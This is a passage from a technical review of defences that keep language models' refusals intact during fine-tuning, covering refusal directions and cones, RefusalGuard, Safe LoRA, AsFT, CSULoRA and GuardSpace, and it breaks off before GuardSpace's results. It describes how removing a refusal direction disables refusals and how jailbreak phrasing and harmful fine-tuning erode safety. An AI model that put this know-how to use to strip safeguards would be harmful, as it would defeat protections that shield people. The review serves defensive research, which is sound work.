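The strongest direction in the later layers predicted well whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the refusals. The weaker directions mostly responded to the form of a jailbreak, not its harmful content. At layer 14, one direction responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and counted slightly against refusal. Another responded to prompts that tell the model to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". When Pan and colleagues removed that direction, the model stopped refusing jailbreaks written by PAIR, an automatic attack that often uses this phrase, but still refused other kinds.

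They also suppressed most of the weaker directions together and left the strongest one unchanged. Refusals became less frequent, so the weaker directions evidently feed into the strongest.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging hidden states. They started from a random vector and adjusted it to meet three conditions: removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves the answers to harmless requests as they were. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works this way. Such a region is a refusal cone. Given perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, it contains every combination with weights of zero or more:

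$$\mathcal{R}_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

For b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. The span of b₁ and b₂ is the entire plane, including directions such as (−1, 0) that would weaken refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in small models.

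Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing one lowered the model's activity along the other in later layers, because each layer mixes its inputs. The researchers therefore searched for directions that could be removed without changing activity along the others at any layer, and found several. Each new direction was weaker than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together suppressed refusal more than removing the usual refusal direction did. This suggests that the directions belong to partly separate mechanisms. However, all the searches used the same target answers, which the researchers had produced with the usual refusal direction, so the directions may be different ways of producing the same effect.

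### Whether one direction is enough

More recent work partly supports using a single direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough both to cause and to suppress them, and adding more helped little. Several different single directions worked about equally well. For refusals that come from an instruction to decline every request, even five dimensions did not give reliable control.

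The requests used to compute a refusal direction also matter. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusal directions for 11 categories of request, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. The choice mattered more when directions were removed, however. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction computed from a single category undid at most 14.1% of refusals on a mixed test set, while removing one computed from all 11 categories undid 81.1%. A defender who protects only one direction might therefore gain a lot by computing it from more varied requests.

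The number of directions may also depend on how developers trained the model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove with a single vector.

Even if refusal can be switched off along one direction, fine-tuning may weaken it along another. It could damage one of the weaker features that Pan and colleagues found, such as the one that helps the model recognize PAIR jailbreaks. A penalty on the main direction, computed on math problems as in ProCon, might not reflect the damage because math problems contain no such jailbreaks. Protecting more directions would help if the update also moved the hidden states for math problems along the weaker feature, but not if the damage appeared only on jailbreaks.

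### How RefusalGuard works

Asif and Amiri, who developed *RefusalGuard*, start from representation fine-tuning (ReFT), a method that leaves all of the model's weights frozen. It trains small modules that edit the hidden states at chosen layers and token positions while the model runs. A module changes a hidden state h to

$$\tilde h = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

Here R is a thin matrix that extracts a few coordinates of h, and Wh + b gives the values those coordinates should have. The module computes the difference and adds it back to the hidden state. Training changes only R, W and b, not the original weights, so switching the modules off restores the original model.

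Nothing in this procedure keeps the edits away from refusal. Before training, Asif and Amiri therefore extract a refusal cone from the aligned model at each edited layer, following Wollschläger and colleagues, and store its perpendicular vectors as the columns of a matrix B. The product BBᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace they span. The training loss penalizes the part of each edit inside that subspace:

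$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell\in S}\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|P_\ell(x)|}\sum_{p\in P_\ell(x)}\left\|B_\ell B_\ell^\top\big(\tilde h_p^{(\ell)}-h_p^{(\ell)}\big)\right\|^2\right]$$

S is the set of edited layers, P_ℓ(x) is the set of edited positions in input x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the edit to a hidden state is (0.5, −2, 3) and the refusal subspace consists of the first two coordinates. The penalty is λ(0.5² + 2²) = 4.25λ, and the change of 3 in the last coordinate adds nothing. If the anchor were only the first coordinate, the penalty would be 0.25λ, and the change of −2 in the second coordinate would also go unpenalized.

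Like the penalties on a single direction, this penalty is symmetric, because it covers the whole subspace and not just the cone. But it compares each hidden state with its value just before the edit, whereas ProCon compares it with its value in the original model. The penalty therefore doesn't count shifts that appear in later layers. An edit at layer 8 could avoid the refusal subspace there and still shift the refusal coordinates at layer 12, after the frozen layers in between have processed it. This is a realistic concern because Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions affect each other in later layers.

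### Results after ten harmful examples

In their main test, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned five aligned models on only ten harmful examples. They compared RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA and with two other methods that work on hidden states. Circuit Breaker trains a model to divert the hidden states that lead to harmful answers, and RepBend pushes the hidden states of safe and unsafe behavior apart. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with attack success and the share of answers with the top harmfulness rating measured on AdvBench.

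| Method | Attack success rate | Top harmfulness rating | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 67% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0% | 34% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 28% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85% | 21% | 67.0% |

Attack success was similarly low on two other sets of harmful requests, at 2.0% on DirectHarm4 and 1.8% on JailbreakBench. Across all five models, which range from 2 to 14 billion parameters, AdvBench attack success was between 69% and 74% with LoRA and below 2% with RefusalGuard.

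The harmfulness ratings are much less favorable. With RefusalGuard, 21% of the AdvBench answers were rated at or near the maximum of 5, although the attack success rate was below 1%. The average rating of 1.85 is consistent with the 21% figure, since 21% of answers at 5 and the rest at 1 would average 1.84. On DirectHarm4, 33% of answers received the top rating. The attack success rate and the refusal rate add up to 100% in every row of the results, so an answer scored as a refusal can't count as a successful attack, even if it also contains harmful content. That might explain the gap, but Asif and Amiri do not discuss it. Judged by the ratings, RefusalGuard still has the best AdvBench result in the table, but it reduced harmful answers by only about two thirds.

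RefusalGuard scored 67.0% on GSM8K, nine points below LoRA's 76.0%. In the other four models, the gap was 9 to 10.4 points. The models were trained on harmful examples and not on math, so these scores reflect how much of their existing ability they kept. Without a score for the original model, it is unclear how much of the gap is damage from RefusalGuard. The exact-match scores on GSM8K are higher than the accuracy scores, at 78.0% for LoRA and 71.0% for RefusalGuard, even though exact match is supposed to be stricter.

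None of these tests measures over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that these refusals spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests. Protecting a small subspace could therefore preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests but still allow fine-tuning to change how it handles borderline ones.

### Results after benign fine-tuning

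In their appendix, Asif and Amiri test the more ordinary case, in which the training data contain only math problems, medical questions (MedQA) or general instructions (OpenOrca). They again measure attack success on AdvBench, and they measure accuracy on the task in the training data.

| Model and data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
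|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 42.0% | 5.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenOrca | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

Here RefusalGuard lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 3.7 points, so a model can learn a useful task while the penalty is active. The ratings are again inconsistent with the attack success rates. With LoRA, 42% to 48% of AdvBench answers got the top rating, compared with 24% to 28% with RefusalGuard.

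How much RefusalGuard helps depends on how much ordinary fine-tuning would have weakened the model's safety. Cao and colleagues found that GSM8K training did little harm to Llama 3.1 8B. If that holds for most users, RefusalGuard would add little protection during math training. There is a stronger case for using it with general instruction data, which weakened refusal in both groups' experiments.

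### How much the penalty contributes

Unlike LoRA, RefusalGuard edits hidden states instead of weights and adds a penalty. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty and leaves ordinary ReFT. Asif and Amiri compare results with and without the penalty for Llama 3.1 8B in a separate experiment, whose figures are not comparable with those from the ten-example test.

| Penalty weight λ | Attack success rate | Utility score |
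|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.10 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.20 | 9% | 0.764 |
| 0.50 | 7% | 0.749 |

The model's attack success rate was 7% before training. Training without the penalty raised it to 41%, so editing hidden states is not safe in itself. With λ = 0.10 it rose to 12%, and because nothing else changed, the 29-point difference comes from the penalty. Each increase in the penalty lowered attack success, whereas Zhu and colleagues got erratic results when they varied the weight of their penalty. The ten-example test supports the same reading, since both LoRA and ReFT without the penalty quickly made the model more compliant.

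On harmful prompts, the aligned model's activity was split almost evenly among four refusal directions. After training without the penalty, the first direction's share was 46% and the fourth's had fallen to 14%. With the penalty, the shares stayed between 22% and 30%. Fine-tuning evidently affects the directions unequally, as one would expect if a single anchor were inadequate.

Asif and Amiri also measured how much of the change in hidden states on harmful prompts lies inside the refusal subspace. After training without the penalty, the part inside was 46% as long as the whole change. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, a random change would have only about 3% of its length inside a given four-dimensional subspace. Training therefore moves hidden states along refusal directions much more than chance would predict.

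Still, this does not establish that several directions protect refusal better than one. Asif and Amiri say they varied the number of directions but report no results from this. A run with a single direction and the same penalty weight would be the most useful addition. As with ProCon, a control run with unrelated directions would also help.

### A direction that points back to earlier training

The methods so far find their anchors by comparing hidden states on different kinds of request or answer. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, compare stages of training instead. Their starting point is that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo several things a model learned late, eroding safety and restoring abilities that developers had trained the model to forget. They propose that a long early phase of training establishes a dominant pattern of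 behavior and that later phases, including alignment, move the model only a short way from it, so further fine-tuning tends to carry the model back.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar rebound. After models had trained on misaligned answers, training on ordinary Alpaca data quickly made them behave well again. In a second experiment, models trained on safe answers soon lost that safety when they trained on unsafe ones, however long the safety training had lasted. The first experiment is better evidence for a pull toward earlier behavior, because unsafe data would make models less safe even without such a pull. It also shows that the pull need not be harmful, since the behavior that returns depends on how the model behaved before.

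To measure the pull, Poppi and Lukas define a reversion direction, v_rev, in hidden-state space. It points from the aligned model toward a "witness", their reference for the earlier training phase. During fine-tuning, they compute the cosine between v_rev and the drift in the model's hidden states. A cosine of 1 would mean the model is moving straight back toward the witness.

In their main setting, the cosine between v_rev and the drift was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20. Squaring 0.647 gives v_rev's share of the drift's squared length, about 42%. That is a lot for one direction, though more than half lies in other directions. The researchers measured the cosine at 24 points across their runs, and each time it exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. This test is easy to pass because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular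 to almost everything. Hidden states also do not drift at random, so many other directions might pass it.

Poppi and Lukas obtained stronger evidence by fine-tuning the model again while selectively blocking movement along v_rev. After 100 steps, harmfulness was 8.5% (± 1.5 points), compared with 19.0% (± 4.0 points) without the block, with little loss in task performance. The cosine changed from 0.648 to −0.211. If the block had only cancelled the movement along v_rev, the cosine would have ended near zero. The negative value means that the model finished slightly farther from its earlier state than it began, so some of the safety gain may come from pushing the model away from that state rather than just stopping its return.

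Poppi and Lukas call v_rev a "causally relevant mediator" of early reversion in their own setup, and the experiment supports that description. They do not claim that v_rev is the only safety direction, and they acknowledge that they observe only a stand-in for the dominant pattern of behavior. Harmfulness was still 8.5% with the direction blocked, so a defender could not rely on this anchor alone.

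Evidence also suggests that fine-tuning can restore a model's old behavior without reversing the edit that changed it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models whose behavior researchers had altered by building a steering direction into the weights. Later fine-tuning often brought the old behavior back but left the edit largely in place. The updates affected the steering direction 2.9 times as much as random directions, but they were almost perpendicular to the change that would have reversed the edit (average cosine 0.071). The old behavior must have returned through other parts of the model, where a constraint on the edited direction would not have stopped it.

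## Keeping weight updates close to the alignment direction

The penalties on hidden states measure drift only on the text that the developer runs through the model. A constraint on the weights doesn't require such text, because the weight update is the same for every input. Safe LoRA and AsFT both base this kind of constraint on the alignment direction, V = W_aligned − W_base. Safe LoRA uses V to correct an update after training, while AsFT uses it in a penalty during training.

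### How Safe LoRA corrects a finished update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assumed that V captures what makes a model safe, and that fine-tuning erodes refusals when its updates depart from V. They treat each weight matrix separately. Once ordinary LoRA training has produced an update ΔW = BA, the method has three steps:

1. Build a projector from V:

$$P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

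2. Project the update and compare the result with the original:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\langle \Delta W,\,P\Delta W\rangle_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|P\Delta W\|_F}$$

3. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with PΔW. Otherwise leave ΔW alone.

This is the cosine between the two matrices when each is flattened into a vector, whose norm is ‖·‖_F. The projector keeps only the part of the update that lies in the span of V's columns, so the update can change the layer's output only within that span.

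Suppose alignment training changed only the first of a layer's two outputs:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

VᵀV has no inverse here, so P uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts only the directions with nonzero strength. The similarity is 1/√10, or about 0.32. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA would replace the update and remove the change of 3 in the second output. Safe LoRA uses a threshold because projecting every matrix could also remove what the model learned about the task.

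Hsu and colleagues applied LoRA to the query and value matrices in the attention layers of Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal keyword. MT-Bench rates general answer quality from 1 to 10, and Rouge-1 measures word overlap with reference summaries.

| Training data | Method | Average harmfulness (1–5) | Attack success rate | Usefulness |
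|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1.058 | 3.03% | MT-Bench 6.31, Rouge-1 34% |
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 4.66 | 95.76% | MT-Bench 4.54 |
| 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 1.055 | 3.03% | MT-Bench 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 2.63 | 45.45% | Rouge-1 50.66% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 1.297 | 8.79% | Rouge-1 49.79% |
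| Alpaca | LoRA | 2.25 | 86.67% | MT-Bench 5.06 |
| Alpaca | Safe LoRA | 1.09 | 6.67% | MT-Bench 5.62 |

For the dialogue summaries, the researchers used a threshold of 0.35 and projected seven matrices, about 11% of those that LoRA had updated. For the purely harmful data, they projected every updated matrix. Other models were harder to protect. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, projecting about 35% of the matrices halved attack success on the poisoned summaries, from 20.61% to 10.30%. In a Gemma model, attack success fell from 93.33% to 32.42%, and the summarization score fell by about 3.5 points.

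### When the exact projector changes nothing

The example worked because V had rank one. If V is square and none of its singular values is zero, it has an inverse, and the projector reduces to the identity matrix:

$$P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top = V\,V^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top = I$$

This happens if the last entry of V in the example is changed from 0 to 1. The columns of V then span the whole plane, so PΔW equals ΔW and the similarity is 1. No threshold below 1 would select the update, and projecting it anyway would not change it.

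This problem can arise in practice. The query and value matrices in Llama-2-7b-Chat are 4,096 by 4,096, and training that updates every weight will rarely leave a singular value at exactly zero. Later measurements put the effective rank of the Llama 2 weight difference at about 700, but effective rank largely discounts weak directions, while the exact projector keeps them as fully as strong ones. V can therefore have an effective rank of 700 and still produce the identity.

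Safe LoRA's main results come from a different matrix, which Hsu and colleagues introduced to save time:

$$C=\frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

C took 0.0086 seconds to compute, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact projector. They call C an approximation, but along a direction where V has singular value σ, it multiplies the update by σ²/‖V‖_F, whereas a true projector multiplies it by 1 or 0. C also doubles when V doubles, while a true projector does not depend on the overall size of V.

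The same small update shows how much this matters:

| V | C | Similarity | Share of the update's length that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 1) | diag(2.85, 0.32) | 0.6 | 95% |
| diag(0.03, 0.01) | diag(0.028, 0.003) | 0.6 | 0.95% |

Here diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two versions of V point in the same direction and give the same similarity, so a threshold would select the update with both or with neither. If the update were selected, the smaller V would nearly erase it.

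Real weight differences are probably closer to the second row. For a square matrix, the multipliers in C add up to ‖V‖_F, so their average equals the root-mean-square entry of V, which is roughly how much alignment training changed a typical weight. If that change were 0.001 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ‖V‖_F would be about 4.1. Even if all of V's strength were spread evenly over just 700 directions, C would multiply the update by only about 0.006 (4.1/700) along each of them and by zero elsewhere.

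Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by deleting the updates it selects. On purely harmful data, where it projected every matrix, the model's harmfulness, attack success and MT-Bench scores were almost identical to the original model's, which fits this explanation. On the summarization data, the method changed only seven matrices, so most of the update remained. V may still be useful for choosing those seven. One could test this by comparing Safe LoRA with deleting the same seven updates outright and with deleting seven chosen at random.

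Hsu and colleagues tested the exact projector on the 100 harmful examples and got an average harmfulness of 1.18. If the projector had been the identity, the score should have stayed at LoRA's 4.66. Either V lacked full rank in their matrices or the computed projector differed from the formula, perhaps because inverting a nearly singular VᵀV magnifies rounding errors. They don't discuss this. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) uses the same exact projector formula to measure how far each layer's update departs from the alignment subspace, and prunes layers on that basis. It uses the pseudoinverse, which avoids the error when V lacks full rank, but a full-rank square V still gives the identity and a distance of zero for every update.

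### AsFT: the same anchor as a training penalty

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that projecting some layers after training can disrupt features that the layers learned together, and so reduce task performance. AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning) instead applies the constraint while the model is learning. It splits each update into a part inside the alignment subspace and a part outside it, and penalizes the outside part:

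$$\Delta W = P\Delta W + (I-P)\Delta W,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|(I-P)\Delta W\|^2$$

In the rank-one example, the outside part is the change of 3 in the second output, so the penalty is 9λ. The change of 1 in the first output adds no penalty. AsFT allows movement along its anchor and discourages all other movement, whereas ProCon and RefusalGuard discourage movement along their anchors.

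The main experiment trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 1,000 examples from AG News, a dataset for sorting news articles into four topics, with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen malicious requests that a moderation model flagged as unsafe.

| Poison ratio | Harmful score: LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | Accuracy: LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
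| 0 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.05 | 16.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 81.0% | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| 0.10 | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| 0.15 | 24.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% | 84.3% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| 0.20 | 46.8% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 83.8% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| Average | 21.52% | 6.76% | 4.08% | 83.26% | 80.98% | 83.78% |

AsFT's lower average harmful score comes entirely from the highest poison ratio, 0.20. Over the other four ratios, Safe LoRA averages 3.45% and AsFT 3.60%. The result at 0.20 may also depend on how many matrices Safe LoRA was allowed to change. Hsu and colleagues projected 7, 18 and 34 matrices when 10%, 30% and 50% of the data was harmful. Yang and colleagues list a single setting of 40, chosen to balance safety and accuracy. AsFT's accuracy advantage is more consistent, at 2.3 to 5.7 points in every poisoned run.

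Safety was harder to preserve when fine-tuning on math. Averaged over the same poison ratios, the harmful score on GSM8K was 39.92% with LoRA, 28.32% with Safe LoRA and 12.12% with AsFT. At a ratio of 0.20, it was still 20.8% with AsFT. Accuracy was about 24% with all three methods. AsFT also had the lowest harmful score in the other models that Yang and colleagues trained on AG News at a poison ratio of 0.10. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the score was 73.6% with LoRA, 26.4% with Safe LoRA and 15.2% with AsFT.

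### The narrow safety basin

Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by describing how safety varies with the model's weights. Earlier work had described a safety basin, a region around an aligned model in which small random changes to the weights leave it safe. Outside the basin, safety collapses. Yang and colleagues add that the basin is long in the alignment direction and narrow in harmful directions, and call it the narrow safety basin.

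To find harmful directions, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10 to 500 purely harmful examples and subtracted the aligned weights from the result. They also measured how far they could move a model's weights in each direction before it became unsafe:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
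| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The cosine between the harmful directions and the alignment direction averaged only 0.00063. Yang and colleagues concluded that harmful updates lie mainly in the space orthogonal to the alignment direction, and that penalizing updates in that space would keep the model safe.

The measurements support the claim that harmful updates are nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, but not the converse, that orthogonal updates are harmful. A model has so many weights that nearly every update is close to orthogonal, including those that teach it to classify news. Small random changes within the safety basin are also nearly orthogonal, yet they leave the model safe.

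Yang and colleagues report a baseline cosine of 0.00849 between random directions and the alignment direction. The cosine for harmful directions is lower, which they take as evidence that the alignment direction encodes safety. But both cosines are below 0.01% when squared, so more than 99.99% of even a random direction's squared length lies in the space that AsFT is supposed to treat as dangerous.

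The baseline is also too large to be what its name suggests. For independent random entries centered on zero, the typical size of the cosine is one divided by the square root of the number of entries. This is about 0.00024 for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and far smaller for the whole model. The reported value is about 35 times the single-matrix figure and stays between 0.00848 and 0.00849 in all six table rows. It might come from random entries with a nonzero average, or from averaging the absolute cosines of much smaller pieces. Compared with 0.00024, the harmful directions are slightly more aligned with V than chance would predict, not less.

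A comparison with benign updates would be more useful. Yang and colleagues say they computed benign directions, but their table gives only harmful and random ones. If benign and harmful directions have similar cosines with the alignment direction, those cosines can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of update.

A near-zero cosine with V also doesn't mean the penalty will be large. The cosine compares an update with V as a whole, while the projector keeps anything in the span of V's columns. With the rank-one V from the example, an update whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top right corner has a cosine of zero with V, but the projector keeps all of it.

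The projector also preserves updates along V regardless of their sign. The update ΔW = −V turns the aligned model back into its base model and undoes all of its safety training. Because PΔW = −V, the exact version of Safe LoRA would give this update a similarity of 1, and the exact AsFT penalty would be zero. The harmful updates that Yang and colleagues measured were not of this kind, since their cosines would then have been strongly negative. But the subspace does contain this update, so not every update within it is safe.

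### What AsFT's penalty measures in practice

If V is square and full-rank, I − P would be zero for the exact projector P, so AsFT's penalty would disappear. The method section of the 2026 conference paper gives only the exact formula, but in the first version, from 2025, Yang and colleagues say they replace P with Safe LoRA's matrix C to save computation.

The replacement prevents the penalty from vanishing, but it changes what the penalty measures. If C is close to zero, then I − C is close to the identity, and

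$$\lambda\,\|(I-C)\Delta W\|^2\approx\lambda\,\|\Delta W\|^2$$

For V = diag(0.03, 0.01) and the update from the example, the penalty is 9.89λ, while a penalty on the squared length of the whole update would be 10λ. AsFT would then mostly limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights from the aligned model, in any direction.

Yang and colleagues present an ablation as support for the basin, but it also fits this reading. When they penalized the part of the update outside the alignment subspace, the harmful score fell as λ increased, and accuracy stayed stable until λ exceeded 10. Penalizing the part inside it left the harmful score high at every λ. If C is tiny, the inside penalty ‖CΔW‖² is almost zero whatever direction V points in, so it could hardly have had an effect. With the exact projector and a full-rank V, the outside penalty should have done nothing and the inside penalty should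 have restrained the whole update.

This leaves open whether the alignment direction produces AsFT's measured safety gains, though it doesn't cast doubt on the gains themselves. AsFT still needs to be compared with a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖² whose strength is tuned separately. If this penalty does as well, the benefit comes from smaller updates.

### Keeping only the strong directions

One way to make the projector selective is to discard V's weak directions. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strongest directions that together account for 95% of V's squared length. It also uses two projectors, one for the layer's outputs and one for its inputs, so an update counts as fully aligned only if it responds to the same inputs as V and pushes the outputs in the same directions.

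The two projectors divide an update into four blocks. CSULoRA leaves the fully aligned block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_b},\qquad \lambda_b=\frac{E_b}{E_{\text{aligned}}+0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

where E is a block's squared length. Suppose the fully aligned block holds 10% of the total and one other block holds 90%. Then λ_b = 0.9/(0.1 + 0.05) = 6, and the larger block shrinks to a seventh of its size. A block that made up only a small part of the update would survive almost intact. Even when nothing is aligned, the method never shrinks a block to less than 1/21 of its size.

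This removes the need for a similarity threshold, which doesn't transfer well between models. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.35, it selected so few matrices that the results barely differed from plain LoRA. To test CSULoRA, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 examples, 5% of them harmful. Attack success, which they measured by searching for refusal phrases, was 2.69% in the original model, 60.58% after LoRA and 1.73% after the CSULoRA correction. The average instruction-following score rose from 73.57% to 82.96% with LoRA and was 79.20% after the correction, so the model kept about 60% of the gain.

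The researchers describe their subspace as only a proxy, which may be incomplete or mixed with other things the model learned during alignment. Whether safety has its own subspace in the weights is disputed. The experiments also don't include a version that shrinks the whole update by a constant factor, so they can't separate the effect of V from the effect of a smaller update.

### Access to the base model

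Developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen usually release the base weights needed to compute V, and a company that fine-tunes its own models for customers will have them. But someone who adapts a model released only in its chat version can't compute V directly.

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on a few harmful examples and used the result in place of the base model. Safe LoRA performed almost the same as before. This is reassuring in practice, but surprising if the details of V matter, because a brief harmful fine-tune changes the weights very differently from full alignment training.

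Yang and colleagues also offer a version of AsFT that works without the base model. It uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers fine-tuning toward the space orthogonal to them. On AG News with a poison ratio of 0.10, averaged over five dataset sizes, this version lowered the harmful score from 14.80% to 9.04%, while standard AsFT lowered it to 3.20%. Accuracy was about 84% in every case. For a developer without the base weights, a plain penalty on the size of the update would be simpler to try and would need no harmful data.

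## Restricting updates to directions that leave safe answers unchanged

Safe LoRA and AsFT limit the directions in which an update can change a layer's output, whatever the input. Another option is to limit which inputs the update responds to. If the update maps to zero the layer inputs that harmful prompts produce, the layer's output for those inputs stays the same, however much the update changes its output for others. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to LoRA adapters in a method called GuardSpace, which needs a few hundred harmful prompts but no base model.

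### How GuardSpace works

GuardSpace gives the adapters a special starting point and uses a projector to restrict what they can change. To build both, Zhang and colleagues run harmful prompts through the aligned model and record the inputs that reach each weight matrix W. They collect these inputs as the columns of a matrix X and compute C = XXᵀ, which measures how strongly the prompts activate each input direction.

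To choose the starting point, they multiply W by C before splitting it with singular value decomposition, then undo the multiplication:

$$WC=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top C^{-1}$$

Multiplying W by C ranks its components by how much they contribute on harmful prompts. GuardSpace freezes the strongest components, which Zhang and colleagues call safety-relevant, and initializes the LoRA matrices B and A from the 128 weakest. But the ranking doesn't compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the strongest components probably also include much of the model's ordinary language processing.

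This controls only where the adapters start. B and A can still learn a change that cancels what the frozen components do, so GuardSpace also needs the projector. If a direction q satisfies Cq = 0, then ‖Xᵀq‖² = qᵀCq = 0, which means that q is perpendicular to every recorded input. GuardSpace collects all such directions as the columns of a matrix Q̂ and applies the adapters only through P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ:

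$$W_{\text{new}}=W+(B^*A^*-BA)P,\qquad PX=0\;\Rightarrow\;W_{\text{new}}X=WX$$

Here BA is the starting value and B\*A\* the trained one. Subtracting BA ensures that the model is unchanged when training begins.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and the only recorded harmful prompt produces x = (2, 0). Let M be the change that training would make without the projector:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\-3&2\end{pmatrix},\quad MP=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

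| Input | Change without the projector, Mx | Change with the projector, MPx |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded harmful prompt (2, 0) | (10, −6) | (0, 0) |
| Task example (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| New harmful prompt (2, 1) | (11, −4) | (1, 2) |

The projector erases the first column of M, the only one that the recorded prompt uses. The layer can still learn from the task example. The new harmful prompt resembles the recorded one but also has a second coordinate, through which it receives the whole change meant for the task. The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs and their combinations. Protection for other harmful prompts depends on how much of their activity lies in the same directions.

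### What the guarantee covers in a real model

If every adapted layer leaves its outputs on the recorded prompts unchanged, each later layer also receives the same inputs as before. The protection therefore extends through the whole model and lasts throughout training. But Zhang and colleagues record activations on prompts, so the exact guarantee covers only the probabilities for the first token of the answer. After that, each generated token produces new inputs that may lie outside the recorded set.

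The guarantee is probably also approximate. If 520 prompts had ten tokens each, they would supply 5,200 inputs to a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, and C would probably have no eigenvalue of exactly zero. P would then be zero and the adapters could learn nothing. A usable version has to treat small eigenvalues as zero. Zhang and colleagues label these eigenvalues "≈ 0" in their diagram but do not give a cutoff. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which uses null spaces to block learning from harmful examples in released models, also replaces the exact condition with a threshold.

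The cutoff matters for both safety and learning. A higher one leaves the adapters more room but allows larger changes on harmful prompts.

### Results on five models

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. As in the AsFT tests, the harmful score is the percentage of unsafe answers.

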